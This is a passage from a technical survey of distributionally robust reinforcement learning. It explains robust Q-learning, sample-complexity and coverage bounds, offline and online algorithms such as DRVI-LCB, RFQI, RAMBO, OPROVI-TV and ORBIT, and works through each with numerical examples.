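Roy and colleagues also dropped the requirement that the planner know the dynamics. They describe the uncertainty set as the unknown nominal distribution plus any deviation u from a known set, for example all deviations whose entries sum to zero and whose Euclidean length is at most ρ. Written for rewards, with step size η, their robust Q-learning update is

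Q(s, a) ← (1 − η)Q(s, a) + η [ r + γV(s′) + γ min over u of Σ u(x)V(x) ],

where s′ is the observed next state, V(x) is the highest Q-value in state x, and the sum runs over all states x. The only new term is the last one, a penalty for the worst deviation. Their robust version of temporal-difference learning, which estimates the value of a fixed policy, adds the same penalty to each one-step error.

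For a ball of radius ρ, the penalty is ρ times the Euclidean length of the list of values after subtracting their mean. Suppose there are only two states, and action A from the earlier example leads to the one worth 12 with probability 0.75 and otherwise to the one worth 0. Moving 0.2 of the probability corresponds to a radius of about 0.28, which gives a penalty of 2.4. The observed next state is worth 9 on average, so subtracting the penalty gives an average estimate of 6.6, which is the correct worst case.

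The method can give impossible values when a nominal probability is at or near 0 or 1. Suppose an action always leads to the state worth 0. The same penalty gives a value of −2.4, although no state is worth less than 0, because the ball includes a "distribution" with probabilities of 1.2 and −0.2. The learner can't exclude such cases because it doesn't know the nominal probabilities.

Let κ be the greatest distance, in summed absolute differences, from a deviation in the learner's set to the nearest deviation that yields valid probabilities. Roy and colleagues prove convergence if γ(1 + κ) < 1, with an error of at most γκ/(1 − γ(1 + κ)) times the largest optimal Q-value. In the case just described, κ is 0.4, so γ would have to be below 0.72. With γ = 0.99 and κ = 0.005, the condition holds, but the error bound is 98% of the largest optimal Q-value. If every nominal probability is far enough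 from 0 and 1, κ is zero and the method finds the exact answer. Large problems usually don't meet this requirement, because most next states are impossible after any given action.

For linear features, Roy and colleagues also need the discount-ratio assumption. They offer an alternative without it that follows the gradient of the squared difference between the estimate and its projected robust update. With suitable step sizes, this converges to a local minimum, but that minimum may be far from the robust value. For a similar reason, Tamar and colleagues had decided against pursuing ordinary off-policy methods that converge without a contraction, since little can be said about the solution those methods reach.

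### Robust least-squares policy iteration

Panaganti and Kalathil (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Least Squares Policy Iteration with Provable Performance Guarantees*, extended the theory from evaluating a policy to improving it. Their algorithm estimates the robust value of the current policy by least squares, switches to the actions that look best under that estimate, and repeats. The evaluation step uses several transitions before it bootstraps. An exact robust version would need another nested minimisation for each extra transition, so they compute one penalty from the current value estimate and add it at every step. If the set of deviations is exact, the true robust value still solves the simplified equation.

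Their proof bounds the policy's error at every round, but it also relies on the discount-ratio assumption. For each policy π the algorithm evaluates, there must be an exploration policy whose nominal transitions satisfy the inequality. This condition looks less restrictive, since the exploration policy can choose actions that slip more often.

The gain is small, because the exploration policy's probabilities must also sum to one. Suppose that under π the cart slips with a probability between 0.01 and 0.02. With γ = 0.99, data in which it slips about 1.98% of the time just meet the condition, but β is then 0.9999 and 1/(1 − β) is 10,000. If the upper limit is raised to 0.021, no exploration policy meets the condition, because the data would need a slip probability above 0.99 × 0.021 and a no-slip probability above 0.99 × 0.99, which add up to more than one.

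### Why one observed next state gives a biased target

The penalty in robust Q-learning doesn't depend on the nominal distribution, so one observed next state is enough for an unbiased update. For most other uncertainty sets, the worst-case average is a nonlinear function of that distribution. The dual formula for Kullback-Leibler sets, for example, contains the logarithm of an average. A single sample gives an unbiased estimate of the average but not of its logarithm.

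Action A from the earlier example has a worst-case value of 6.6, both for a total-variation radius of 0.2 and for a Kullback-Leibler radius of 0.094. The learner could observe one next state, treat it as certain, and compute the worst case around it.

With a Kullback-Leibler set, the adversary cannot introduce outcomes that are missing from the sample, so the estimate is either 12 or 0. Its average is 9, the nominal value, so all robustness is lost. With a total-variation set, the adversary moves 0.2 of the probability to the state worth 0, so the estimate is either 9.6 or 0 and its average is 7.2. This is still too high, because the adversary's move has no effect when the sampled state is already the worst one.

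The bias is upward, which is the dangerous direction. For both distances, the worst-case average is a convex function of the nominal distribution, so estimates from small samples can be too high on average but never too low on average. Repeating the update does not remove the bias, because each target is subject to it.

### Remedies for the bias

The most direct remedy is to draw many next states from the same state and action before each update, which requires a simulator that can return to any state. *Central Limit Theorem for Two-Time-Scale Approximate Distributionally Robust RL* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) reports that the number of samples existing methods of this kind need per update grows at least as fast as 1/ε, where ε is the target accuracy.

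Multilevel Monte Carlo reduces the number of samples needed. The learner draws a random number of next states, usually a few and occasionally many. It measures how much the estimate changes as the batch grows, and gives large batches extra weight to make up for their rarity. The average number of samples per update stays bounded, but the method still needs the simulator.

Another option is an uncertainty set that avoids the nonlinearity. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty* (2021) uses one in which the adversary replaces the nominal distribution with any other in a fixed fraction R of cases. The worst case is then 1 − R times the nominal average plus R times the value of the worst state, and one sample gives an unbiased estimate of it. With R = 0.2, action A is worth 7.2. The one-sample method wrongly gave this same figure for total variation, so it had in effect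 solved this milder problem instead.

Wang and Zhang's remedy applies to small Kullback-Leibler sets. When the radius δ is small, the worst-case average is approximately the nominal average minus √(2δ) times the standard deviation of the next state's value. For action A with δ = 0.094, this gives 6.75, close to the exact value of 6.6 even though δ is not very small.

The standard deviation is still nonlinear in the nominal distribution, but it depends only on the average value and the average squared value. A single sample gives an unbiased estimate of each. The algorithm therefore keeps running averages of both and updates them with larger steps than it uses for the Q-function. Its error after n rounds shrinks as 1/√n, the usual rate for averages of random samples.

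The proof requires γ(1 + √(2δ)) < 1. With γ = 0.99, δ must be below about 0.00005, so a slip probability of 0.01 could rise only to about 0.011. Wang and Zhang attribute this limit to worst-case analysis and report that the method works for much larger values of δ in their experiment. The algorithm also needs a fresh next state for every state and action in each round, so it cannot learn from a recorded trajectory.

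### Recent proofs without the ratio assumption

Two recent proofs do not need the discount-ratio assumption. They work with a single trajectory from a fixed behaviour policy and hold for discount factors arbitrarily close to 1.

In the tabular setting, *Provably Efficient Q-learning for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Jiao and Li, 2025) turns each observed next state into a sample from the worst case. For a total-variation set of radius σ, the learner can do this by sometimes replacing one of the best next states with the worst one. For action A and a radius of 0.2, it would replace the state worth 12 in 0.2/0.75, or about 27%, of the cases in which that state occurs, which makes the average exactly 6.6.

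The correct replacement rule depends on the unknown nominal probabilities and on the changing value function. Jiao and Li therefore divide the trajectory into stages. In each stage, the algorithm estimates the rule for one fixed value function while it updates Q with the previous stage's rule.

In an October 2026 revision, they state that the number of samples needed for accuracy ε is, up to constants and logarithms,

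1/(μ ε² (1 − γ)³ max{1 − γ, σ}) + t/(μ(1 − γ)),

where μ is the long-run frequency of the rarest state-action pair and t is the time the trajectory takes to forget its starting point. Halving μ doubles this number if t stays the same. In an earlier bound for a different uncertainty set, which Jiao and Li attribute to Yang and colleagues, it would multiply the number by 512.

The proof still covers only the tabular case and requires the behaviour policy to keep taking every action in every state. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, μ is at most 1 in 10,000, and a cautious operator could make it far smaller or zero. The algorithm's step sizes also depend on μ, so whoever runs it must know or guess μ.

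**Linear features.** In *Finite-Time Convergence of Single-Trajectory Chi-Square Robust Q-Learning*, Mandal, Murthy and Srikant (2025) return to the setting where the ratio assumption first arose. They measure the distance between distributions with the chi-square divergence, Σ (p(s′) − P(s′))²/P(s′). Like the Kullback-Leibler divergence, it allows only outcomes that are possible under the nominal model.

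The worst-case average for this set contains the square root of an expectation. To remove the bias, they use the identity

√z = min over u > 0 of { z/(2u) + u/2 }.

For a fixed u, the right-hand side is linear in z, so one observed next state gives an unbiased estimate. The algorithm learns a suitable u for each state and action along with the other quantities. It keeps u above a small floor because dividing by a tiny u would make the updates unstable, but the floor adds a small bias.

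To avoid the ratio assumption, the algorithm freezes the value function for a block of transitions, fits the robust update of that frozen function, and then replaces it with the fit. The proof treats each fit as an approximation to the exact robust update, which multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so there is no need to prove that the update and projection together form a contraction. Because later updates shrink earlier fitting errors, the errors from all blocks together add at most 1/(1 − γ) times the largest fitting error to the final error.

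This replaces the ratio assumption with an assumption about the features. For every function that the features can express, they must also be able to nearly express its robust update in every state. Being able to express the optimal robust Q-function is not enough. The ice example violates this assumption because the robust update is equal in both states, but the feature makes the estimate on ice twice as large. At w = −50, the fit is off by about 45 on ice, even after the algorithm clips estimates at −100. The theorem's error bound is then above 4,000, although the values can only lie between −100 and 100.

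Mandal and colleagues also require that the influence of the trajectory's starting point fade quickly, that the trajectory reach every state-action pair, and that the data clearly distinguish all the features. Their bound on the number of samples grows as 1/ε⁶, where ε is the error, so halving the error can take 64 times as much data. They ran a neural-network version on a simulated pendulum, but the theorem does not cover that version.

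## Sample-size theorems for fixed datasets: what the data must cover

The number of samples proved sufficient for one algorithm may be more than the problem requires. Theorists therefore also prove lower bounds, which are sample counts below which every algorithm fails on some instance. If an algorithm's requirement matches the lower bound, no other algorithm can do much better in the worst case.

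### Learning with a generative model

A generative model removes the coverage problem, since the learner can query any state and action. Shi, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, derived matching bounds for this setting. Their algorithm queries every state-action pair equally often, uses the observed frequencies as the nominal dynamics, and then plans with the robust Bellman equation. For a total-variation set of radius ρ and K state-action pairs, it comes within ε of the optimal robust value after about

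K / ((1 − γ)² max{1 − γ, ρ} ε²)

samples, ignoring constants and logarithms. For nearly every radius, no algorithm can manage with substantially fewer.

Ordinary reinforcement learning needs K/((1 − γ)³ε²) samples, where K is the number of state-action pairs. Robust reinforcement learning needs the same number while the radius ρ is below 1 − γ, and fewer as ρ grows past that point. With 10,000 state-action pairs, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the ordinary problem takes about 10 billion samples, and the robust problem with radius 0.2 takes about 500 million.

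The reason is that a mistake about the next state matters only to the extent that the possible next states differ in value. In the ordinary problem, the values of the best and worst states can differ by 100. A total-variation adversary narrows this gap by shortening the effective horizon. Shi and colleagues prove that the robust values of any two states differ by at most 1/(γρ), which is about 5 when the radius ρ is 0.2.

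Part of the saving depends on how one measures accuracy. An error of 1 is 1% of the largest possible difference between states in the ordinary problem, but about 20% in the robust one. The formulas imply that the robust learner needs a twentieth as much data as the ordinary learner to reach the same absolute error, but 20 times as much to reach the same percentage error.

The shape of the set matters as well. A chi-square set of radius 1 requires K/((1 − γ)⁴ε²) samples, or a trillion in the same example, and the lower bound again matches. A chi-square adversary can raise the probability of an outcome from p to p + √(ρp(1 − p)). With radius 1, an outcome that nominally occurs once in 10,000 tries can occur about once in 100. A learner with 1,000 samples of that action has a 90% chance of never seeing the outcome, and its estimated worst case then omits the outcome. Under total variation, an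 error in p changes the worst-case probability by no more than the error itself.

Shi and colleagues extend their results to a fixed dataset in which every state-action pair appears with frequency at least μ. In effect, 1/μ replaces K. For total variation, the result improves on Yang and colleagues' 2022 bound by a factor equal to the number of states times the square of the effective horizon. But if the dataset lacks any state-action pair, μ is zero and the bound is infinite.

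### The robust coverage coefficient

A good policy avoids many states and most actions, so it seems wasteful to require data on all of them. *Distributionally Robust Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Near-Optimal Sample Complexity*, by Laixi Shi and Yuejie Chi, requires data only on what the optimal robust policy π* encounters. Apart from a cap explained below, its measure of coverage is

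C = max over s, a and W in U of { d(s, a; π*, W) / d(s, a; β, P) }.

The numerator is how often π* meets the state and action under dynamics W, and the denominator is how often the data contain them.

Suppose the cart brakes on ice in 1 of 1,000 logged episodes, but π* brakes on ice in 1 of 10 episodes under the worst dynamics. The ratio of these frequencies is 100, so the learner needs about 50,000 logged episodes to see 50 examples of braking on ice, compared with about 500 episodes of π* under the worst dynamics. If π* brakes on ice in 1 of 200 episodes under the nominal dynamics, the change of policy accounts for a factor of 5 and the change of dynamics for a factor of 20.

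Shi and Chi cap the numerator at 1/S, where S is the number of states. Their sample count contains the product SC, and the cap limits each state's contribution to this product to at most one divided by the state's frequency in the data. With 1,000 states, the braking example contributes 1,000 to the product instead of 100,000.

The coefficient also depends on the shape of the uncertainty set. Kullback-Leibler sets exclude transitions that are impossible in the nominal environment, so C is finite whenever the data contain every state-action pair that π* visits in that environment. It can still be very large if the adversary makes rare events common. Under total variation, the adversary can send the cart to any state, so the data must contain, for every state, the action that π* would take there. With 1,000 states, radius 0.2 and γ = 0.99, the uncapped coefficient is at least 198, whatever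 the behaviour policy. Total variation therefore requires broad coverage from a fixed dataset, even though it needed relatively few samples with a generative model.

### What three algorithms require

Shi and Chi proved their 2022 bounds for the DRVI-LCB algorithm, which uses Kullback-Leibler sets. It estimates the nominal dynamics from the data, computes each robust target, and subtracts a penalty proportional to 1/√(n·p̂). Here n is the number of times the state-action pair appears in the data, and p̂ is the smallest nonzero estimate among its transition probabilities. The penalty includes p̂ because the adversary can inflate rare outcomes, which are also the hardest to estimate. For a pair with no data, the penalty equals the highest possible return.

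For large radii, a lower bound shows that every algorithm needs more data when rare outcomes matter. For small radii, there is a gap between the upper and lower bounds. The amount of data proved sufficient for DRVI-LCB grows without limit as the radius shrinks to zero. This growth is probably an artifact of the proof, because the problem then turns into ordinary offline learning, which needs only a finite amount of data.

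DRVI-LCB stores a table with a value for every state. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Offline Data* (Panaganti, Xu and colleagues, 2022) replaces the table with general function approximation in robust fitted Q-iteration (RFQI). The dual formula for total variation requires finding the best value of one number for each state-action pair, which is impractical when there are too many pairs to list. RFQI instead trains a second function to predict this number for every pair, fits the Q-function to the resulting robust targets, and repeats both steps.

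RFQI has no penalty for scarce data, so its maximisation may select any action whose value it overestimates. The proof therefore requires the data to cover the states and actions of every policy. Hard pushes make up 1% of the actions in the cautious operator's records, so a policy that always pushes hard has a coverage ratio of at least 100 for some state. RFQI's sample requirement grows as the square of this ratio.

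In this proof, the learner can measure coverage under the nominal dynamics alone, because Panaganti and colleagues assume a fail state that is worth zero under all dynamics. The worst-case dynamics only move probability from other states to the fail state, so no other state is visited more often.

If the two functions cannot represent the correct answers, more data does not remove the resulting error. The bound multiplies this error by the coverage ratio and by 1/(1 − γ)², a combined factor of a million when the ratio is 100 and γ = 0.99. RFQI still did well in simulation. On Hopper, its reward stayed nearly constant under small changes to the stiffness of the leg joint, and under larger changes it fell more slowly than the rewards of the non-robust algorithms.

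P2MPO, the algorithm of Blanchet and colleagues, combines function approximation with coverage of a single policy. It first collects all the nominal models that fit the data well enough, which form a *confidence region*. It then surrounds each of these models with its own uncertainty set and rates a policy by its worst return anywhere:

min over P′ in the confidence region of [ min over W in U(P′) of J(π, W) ].

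The learner chooses the policy with the highest rating. The theory covers some problems with infinitely many states, including ones with kernel or neural-network models. It bounds the amount of data this nested search requires, but not the computation.

| Algorithm | Policies the data must cover | Dynamics under which they must do so | Samples for error ε, up to constants and logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
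| DRVI-LCB | π* only | all in the uncertainty set | SC / (p(1 − γ)⁴ρ²ε²) |
| RFQI | all | nominal only | R²L / (ρ²(1 − γ)⁶ε²) |
| P2MPO | π* only | all in the uncertainty set | proportional to 1/ε² |

In the table, p is the smallest positive transition probability encountered under π* in the nominal environment, R is RFQI's coverage ratio, and L grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate functions. P2MPO's sample size is the number of whole trajectories.

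### Two layers of pessimism

P2MPO's outer minimisation makes it cautious about limited data, and the inner one makes it robust to changed dynamics. Blanchet and colleagues call this combination double pessimism. DRVI-LCB also has both layers, but it uses a penalty instead of a confidence region to account for limited data.

Take again the earlier action, which leads to a state worth 12 with nominal probability 0.75 and otherwise to a state worth 0, with a total-variation radius of 0.2. Suppose that 75% of the recorded trials reached the state worth 12 and that the confidence region is the usual 95% interval.

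| Recorded trials | Lowest plausible nominal chance | Chance after the adversary's move | Doubly pessimistic value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.665 | 0.465 | 5.6 |
| 10,000 | 0.742 | 0.542 | 6.5 |
| Unlimited | 0.75 | 0.55 | 6.6 |

The deduction for limited data falls from about 1.0 to 0.1 and then to zero, but the deduction for changed dynamics stays at 2.4 because trials in the nominal environment give no information about how much the deployment environment will differ from it.

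Shi and Chi tested the two layers separately on a gambling problem. A gambler with a balance between 0 and 50 bets on coin flips and wins by reaching 50. In the data, the coin lands heads 60% of the time. DRVI-LCB came closer to the optimal robust value than the same algorithm without the penalty, and its advantage was greatest when data were scarce.

They then tested the learned policies on coins with other biases. For comparison, they used the best non-robust policy for the nominal 60% coin, computed from the exact probabilities. That policy won most often when the coin was close to 60%, but it did much worse than the robust policies once the chance of heads fell below about 50%.

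### Ordinary offline learning as a worst case

The layer for limited data is also useful on its own. In ordinary offline learning, the learner deploys its policy in the nominal environment but does not know exactly what that environment is. It can therefore prepare for the worst model that fits the data. This is a robust problem whose uncertainty set comes from the dataset rather than from an engineer's guess about deployment.

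*RAMBO-RL* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2022) turned this idea into a practical algorithm. Its set contains every model whose squared total-variation distance from the best-fitting model, averaged over the dataset, is at most a constant ξ. Because the limit applies to the average, the adversary has more freedom where there is less data, and no limit on actions missing from the data. With ξ = 0.001, it can completely change the outcome of an action that makes up 0.1% of the data, but for an action that makes up 10%, it can move at most 10% of the probability.

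Rigter and colleagues take the theory behind this set from earlier work. It guarantees, with high probability, that a policy's worst-case value is no higher than its true value and that the chosen policy is nearly as good as any policy the data cover. Coverage here involves only the true dynamics, since nothing changes at deployment.

Finding the worst model exactly is impractical, so RAMBO alternates between updating the policy and updating the learned model. The policy update uses a mixture of recorded transitions and short simulated runs from the model. The model update makes next states with low estimated value more likely, while still fitting the model to the recorded transitions. The critic estimates these values, so its errors can distort both updates.

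COMBO instead lowers the value estimates directly. *A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports an argument from the RAMBO paper that these reductions leave false peaks in the Q-function, where the policy can get stuck, and that changing the model makes this less likely.

Lin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Regularized Policy Iteration under Transition Uncertainty*, use a simpler set, made up of several models trained on the same data. Their algorithm, RRPI, computes each target with whichever model gives the lowest value. Where data are plentiful, the models might predict values of 9.8, 10 and 10.1, so taking the lowest barely changes the target. Where data are scarce, they might predict 3, 8 and 12, and the low target leads the policy to avoid that region. This doesn't protect against a mistake that all the models share. RRPI also penalises large changes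 to the policy from one round to the next. Lin and colleagues prove that, with exact computation, the worst-case return over the chosen set never falls between rounds.

D4RL is a standard offline benchmark in which random actions score 0 and an expert scores 100. On 18 of its datasets, which use three simulated robots, RRPI averaged 89.1. PMDB, which optimises against a low percentile of plausible models instead of the worst one, averaged 88.2, and RAMBO averaged 68.0. RRPI's lead over PMDB is fragile because it comes entirely from one dataset, Walker2d-Medium-Replay, where RRPI scored 96.4 and PMDB scored 79.9.

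RAMBO's average is below the 73.7 of CQL, a conservative method that needs no model, although Rigter and colleagues had reported that RAMBO outperformed existing methods. The difference comes from the three expert datasets, where RAMBO averages about 44 and CQL about 104. RAMBO has the higher average over the other fifteen. This may be because expert data contain few different actions and so leave RAMBO's adversary unconstrained almost everywhere, but unstable training could also be responsible.

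When Lin and colleagues replaced the worst model with a randomly chosen one, scores fell on all 18 datasets, by 1.2% to 71.9%, and varied more between runs. Planning for the worst model therefore helps when data are limited. But the policies were tested in the same simulated dynamics that produced the data, so the scores are not evidence of robustness to dynamics shift.

### Measuring coverage in advance

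Calculating the robust coverage coefficient requires knowing the optimal robust policy, which the learner is trying to find, and how often that policy reaches each state under dynamics that nobody has sampled. Anyone who could simulate those dynamics accurately could collect training data from them instead.

Even the denominator is uncertain for rare events. If an event is absent from 1,000 independent episodes, its true frequency could be anywhere from zero to about 0.3%. If it occurs in 1 of 10 worst-case episodes under the optimal robust policy, the ratio could be anywhere from about 33 to infinity. The smallest transition probability is similarly hard to estimate, because the rarest outcomes are the most likely to be missing from the data. The bounds also contain unspecified constants, so an engineer cannot use them to calculate how many episodes to record. They show how the required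 sample size scales with the horizon, the accuracy and the coverage, and they take the radius as given.

A learner can still get a guarantee without knowing the coverage. If the confidence region contains the true nominal dynamics, a policy's doubly pessimistic value cannot exceed its robust value. A computed value of 60 then guarantees an expected return of at least 60 anywhere in the uncertainty set, if the search has found the worst model. A value of 5 could mean that the policy is fragile or that there is too little data to show that it is safe.

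## Impossibility and possibility proofs for learning by interaction

A learner with a fixed dataset cannot fill the gaps in it. If the learner can act, it can collect the missing data, but only in the nominal environment. Its policy must still perform well in every environment in the uncertainty set.

In the usual model, each attempt at the task is an *episode* of H steps, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. The learner runs a policy for one episode, then updates it with the new data before the next. Its shortfall in an episode is the best possible robust value minus the robust value of the policy it ran, and its *regret* after K episodes is the sum of these shortfalls. If the regret grows like √K, the average shortfall shrinks like 1/√K, so the average robust value of the learner's policies approaches the best possible. The average shortfall does not shrink to zero if the regret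 grows in proportion to K.

Several of the online algorithms described earlier avoid the exploration problem by assuming that every state and action keeps recurring in the data, but sometimes no policy can produce such data.

### The support-shift counterexample

Lu and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, every algorithm has regret proportional to K on some problem. Their example has two states, two actions and three steps, and can be pictured as a walking robot that earns 1 for each step it is upright and 0 for each step on the ground. The robot starts upright, and in the nominal environment an upright robot never falls. A fallen robot can try to get up in two ways, one of which succeeds with probability p and the other with a lower probability q. The problem has two versions, which differ only in which way works better. The uncertainty set is a total-variation set of radius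 ρ.

With p = 0.9, q = 0.2 and ρ = 0.1, we can work backwards from the last step, where being upright is worth 1 and being on the ground is worth 0.

- At the second step, an upright robot earns 1 and the adversary knocks it over with probability 0.1, so this state is worth 1.9. A fallen robot earns nothing, and the adversary lowers its chance of getting up by 0.1. This state is worth 0.8 if the robot uses the better way and 0.1 if it uses the worse one.
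- At the first step, the robot earns 1 and again falls with probability 0.1. The better way gives a robust value of 1 + 0.9 × 1.9 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 2.79, and the worse way gives 2.72.

The difference of 0.07 is ρ(p − q). To avoid losing it, the learner has to choose the better way of getting up. But in the nominal environment every policy keeps the robot upright and earns 3, so every episode produces the same record in both versions. The learner's probability x of choosing the first way must therefore be the same in both. It loses 0.07(1 − x) per episode in one version and 0.07x in the other, so in at least one of them it loses an average of 0.035 or more per episode. That adds up to at least 35 after 1,000 episodes and 35,000 after a million.

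Better exploration would not help, because no action makes the robot fall. With a generative model, the learner could put the robot on the ground, try each way 20 times, and almost certainly tell 90% from 20%.

The loss in this example is about 2.5% of the robust value, but it grows with the length of the task. Lu and colleagues join copies of the example end to end, which gives a regret proportional to ρHK. With ten copies (30 steps), the learner loses at least 0.35 per episode.

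### Rare states instead of unreachable ones

The learner has nearly the same problem if the upright robot can fall in the nominal environment but almost never does. Lu and colleagues suggest a fall probability of 2^(−H) per step, where H is the number of steps in the task. For a 30-step task this is about one in a billion, so the learner would need tens of millions of episodes, on average, to see one fall.

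This variant casts doubt on an earlier result by Dong and coauthors, who claimed regret of order √K for total-variation sets when every nominal transition can reach every state. The variant meets that condition, so any such bound must get worse as the smallest transition probability shrinks. Lu and colleagues found that the proof misuses a lemma, which invalidates the claimed regret. He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction*, also report essential flaws in the proofs of two lemmas in the 2024 published version of Dong and coauthors' paper.

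### Fail states and the vanishing-minimal-value assumption

We can add a third state to the example, in which the robot is broken, earns nothing and can never leave. A total-variation adversary can move probability to any state, so it now breaks the robot with probability 0.1 instead of knocking it over. The robust value falls to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71, whichever way the robot would try to get up. The learner still doesn't know which way is better, but this no longer lowers the robust value it can achieve.

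The broken state is a *fail state*, which the RFQI proof assumed for fixed datasets. Lu and colleagues use a weaker condition, the *vanishing-minimal-value assumption*, which requires the worst starting state to have a robust value of zero under the best robust policy. Every task with a fail state meets this condition, and so do some tasks without one. For example, suppose a two-step task has two states, only the second gives a reward, and the process moves there from the first with probability exactly ρ in the nominal environment. The adversary can prevent this move, so the first state has a robust value of zero, but it is not a fail state because the nominal process sometimes leaves it.

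The assumption makes learning possible because probability that the adversary moves to a state worth zero contributes nothing to the average. Only the remaining 1 − ρ matters, and all of it lies on transitions that occur in the nominal environment. For any value function V whose minimum is zero,

min over p within radius ρ of Σ p(s′) V(s′) = (1 − ρ) · min over q of Σ q(s′) V(s′),

where q ranges over all distributions with q(s′) ≤ P(s′)/(1 − ρ) for every next state s′. The right-hand side reweights nominal transitions and never needs an unseen one.

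Action A from the earlier example leads to a state worth 12 with probability 0.75 and otherwise to a state worth 0. With a radius of 0.2, no transition may become more than 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as likely. The worst q therefore raises the probability of the bad outcome from 0.25 to 0.3125 and lowers the probability of the good outcome to 0.6875. The average is then 8.25, and multiplying it by 0.8 gives 6.6, the same worst case as before.

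He et al. prove that when there are fail states, the worst-case dynamics never make a transition to any other state more likely than it is under the nominal dynamics. States that are rare in training are therefore also rare in the worst case, so mistakes there matter little. In the fail states themselves, the choice of action makes no difference.

An engineer cannot simply invent a fail state to make the theorem apply, because a robust adversary will use it, even though a state that the process never reaches is harmless in ordinary reinforcement learning. Adding the broken state lowered the robust value from 2.79 to 2.71 and removed any reason to learn how to get up. The learner has then solved the wrong problem if the real robot can fall but cannot break.

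### OPROVI-TV

Lu and colleagues' algorithm, OPROVI-TV (Optimistic Robust Value Iteration for total variation), repeats three steps in every episode:

1. Estimate the nominal dynamics from the transition counts so far.
2. Work backwards from the last step with the robust Bellman equation, adding a bonus to each estimate. The bonus is larger for actions with few trials and for actions whose next states differ widely in estimated value.
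3. Run the policy that looks best under these estimates and add the new transitions to the data.

The second step is pessimistic about deployment and optimistic about the nominal environment. Suppose 75 of 100 trials of action A reached the state worth 12. The doubly pessimistic calculation for fixed datasets used the lower end of the confidence interval, which gave the action a value of 5.6. An optimistic learner uses the upper end, about 0.835, and subtracts the adversary's 0.2, which gives 7.6. If no other action has a higher estimate, the learner tries A again, and the estimate falls towards the true value of 6.6 as trials accumulate.

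OPROVI-TV also keeps a lower estimate for each action, which it uses to set the size of the bonus but not to choose actions. At the end, it returns one of the policies it ran, picked at random. Under the vanishing-minimal-value assumption, its robust value is within ε of the best after about

min{H, 1/ρ} · H²SA/ε²

episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms, where S and A are the numbers of states and actions. The bound holds for sufficiently small ε.

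Without robustness, the minimum is H and the formula becomes H³SA/ε², which matches the known lower bound for ordinary online learning. With a horizon of 100 and a radius of 0.1, the minimum is 10, so robust learning needs about a tenth as many episodes. As with a generative model, it needs fewer because its values span a narrower range, here at most 10. Even so, with 10,000 state-action pairs and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 100 billion episodes for the robust problem and a trillion for the ordinary one.

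The formula has the same form as Shi and colleagues' bound for a generative model, except that H replaces the effective horizon and the formula counts whole episodes instead of single transitions. Once the assumption rules out support shift, the need to explore makes learning only slightly harder.

The algorithm can also learn in a discounted task where no transition can be more than 1/(1 − ρ) times as likely as in the nominal environment. Lu and colleagues prove this only for discount factors of at most 1 − ρ. That restriction is almost the same as the discount-ratio assumption for data from the nominal environment, though here the task is tabular.

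### Which tasks have a fail state

Many simulated control tasks qualify. In the cart-pole task, a fallen pole is a fail state because it ends the episode and all further reward. A walking robot's fall is also a fail state if it ends the episode. Tasks that reward only reaching a goal qualify if they contain an inescapable trap.

A task in which the robot can recover from a fall may not qualify. If it doesn't, it resembles the original counterexample, because good worst-case performance depends on a skill the robot never practises. An engineer who can start simulated episodes with the robot on the ground, or change the simulator's physics, can avoid this problem.

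The sign of the reward matters too. If a delivery robot receives a reward of −1 for every step until it arrives, a crash that ends the episode also stops the negative rewards, so the crash is one of the best outcomes instead of the worst. The engineer can fix this by assigning the lowest possible reward to every step after a crash.

Lu and colleagues make a similar change in an inventory control problem. A shop orders up to Q units per period, can store up to I units, and can owe customers up to B units. Any larger backlog leads to a fail state, in which the shop pays the maximum cost for the rest of the episode. The number of episodes OPROVI-TV needs then grows in proportion to (B + I)Q, regardless of how large demand can get.

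This fail state is a modelling choice, since a real shop with a large backlog can usually recover. The uncertainty set is also larger than changes in demand justify. It lets the adversary send a fully stocked shop straight into the fail state, even when the highest possible demand could not empty its shelves. With a radius of 0.05 and 52 weekly orders, a shop that is safe under nominal demand would have only a 7% chance of getting through the year against this adversary. The guarantee remains valid, but the learned policy may be too cautious.

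### The supremal visitation ratio

Fail states help because a total-variation adversary can move probability to them from anywhere. Kullback-Leibler and chi-square adversaries can only raise the probability of outcomes that are possible under the nominal dynamics, which may include rare states where the choice of action matters.

He and colleagues therefore measure how much more often the worst case visits a state than the nominal environment does. Let d_h(s; π) be the probability that policy π is in state s at step h under the nominal dynamics, and let q_h(s; π) be the same probability under the worst dynamics for π. The *supremal visitation ratio* is

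C = max over π, h and s of { q_h(s; π) / d_h(s; π) }.

The robust coverage coefficient for fixed datasets compares the optimal policy in the worst case with the behaviour policy in the nominal environment. Here, C compares the same policy in both environments because the learner can run any policy, so it measures only the effect of dynamics shift. For the cart policy that always pushes hard, the ratio for the end zone is 5 (1 in 2 pushes in the worst case against 1 in 10 in the nominal environment). In the support-shift counterexample, C is infinite.

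Their algorithm, ORBIT (Online Robust Bellman Iteration), follows the same three steps as OPROVI-TV, with a different bonus for each type of uncertainty set. It needs no fail state. In the table, p is the smallest positive transition probability in the nominal environment, and the episode counts leave out constants and logarithms.

| Algorithm and set | Condition | Episodes for error ε |
|---|---|---|
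| OPROVI-TV, total variation | vanishing minimal value | min{H, 1/ρ} H²SA / ε² |
| ORBIT, total variation | finite C | C S³AH⁴ / ε² |
| ORBIT, chi-square | finite C | (1 + √ρ)² C S³AH⁴ / ε² |
| ORBIT, Kullback-Leibler | finite C, known p | (1 + H√S/(ρp))² C SAH² / ε² |

ORBIT's wider scope makes its guarantee much weaker. With 1,000 states, a horizon of 100 and a radius of 0.1, its bound for total variation is a billion times that of OPROVI-TV, even if C is 1. Some of this gap may come from the proof technique.

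The dependence on C, however, is unavoidable. For each of the three types of set, He et al. prove that every algorithm has regret of at least order √(CK) on some problem. The number of episodes needed must therefore grow in proportion to C, as it does in ORBIT's bounds. If a state matters in the worst case but appears in only one of every C training episodes, the learner needs about C episodes to observe it each time.

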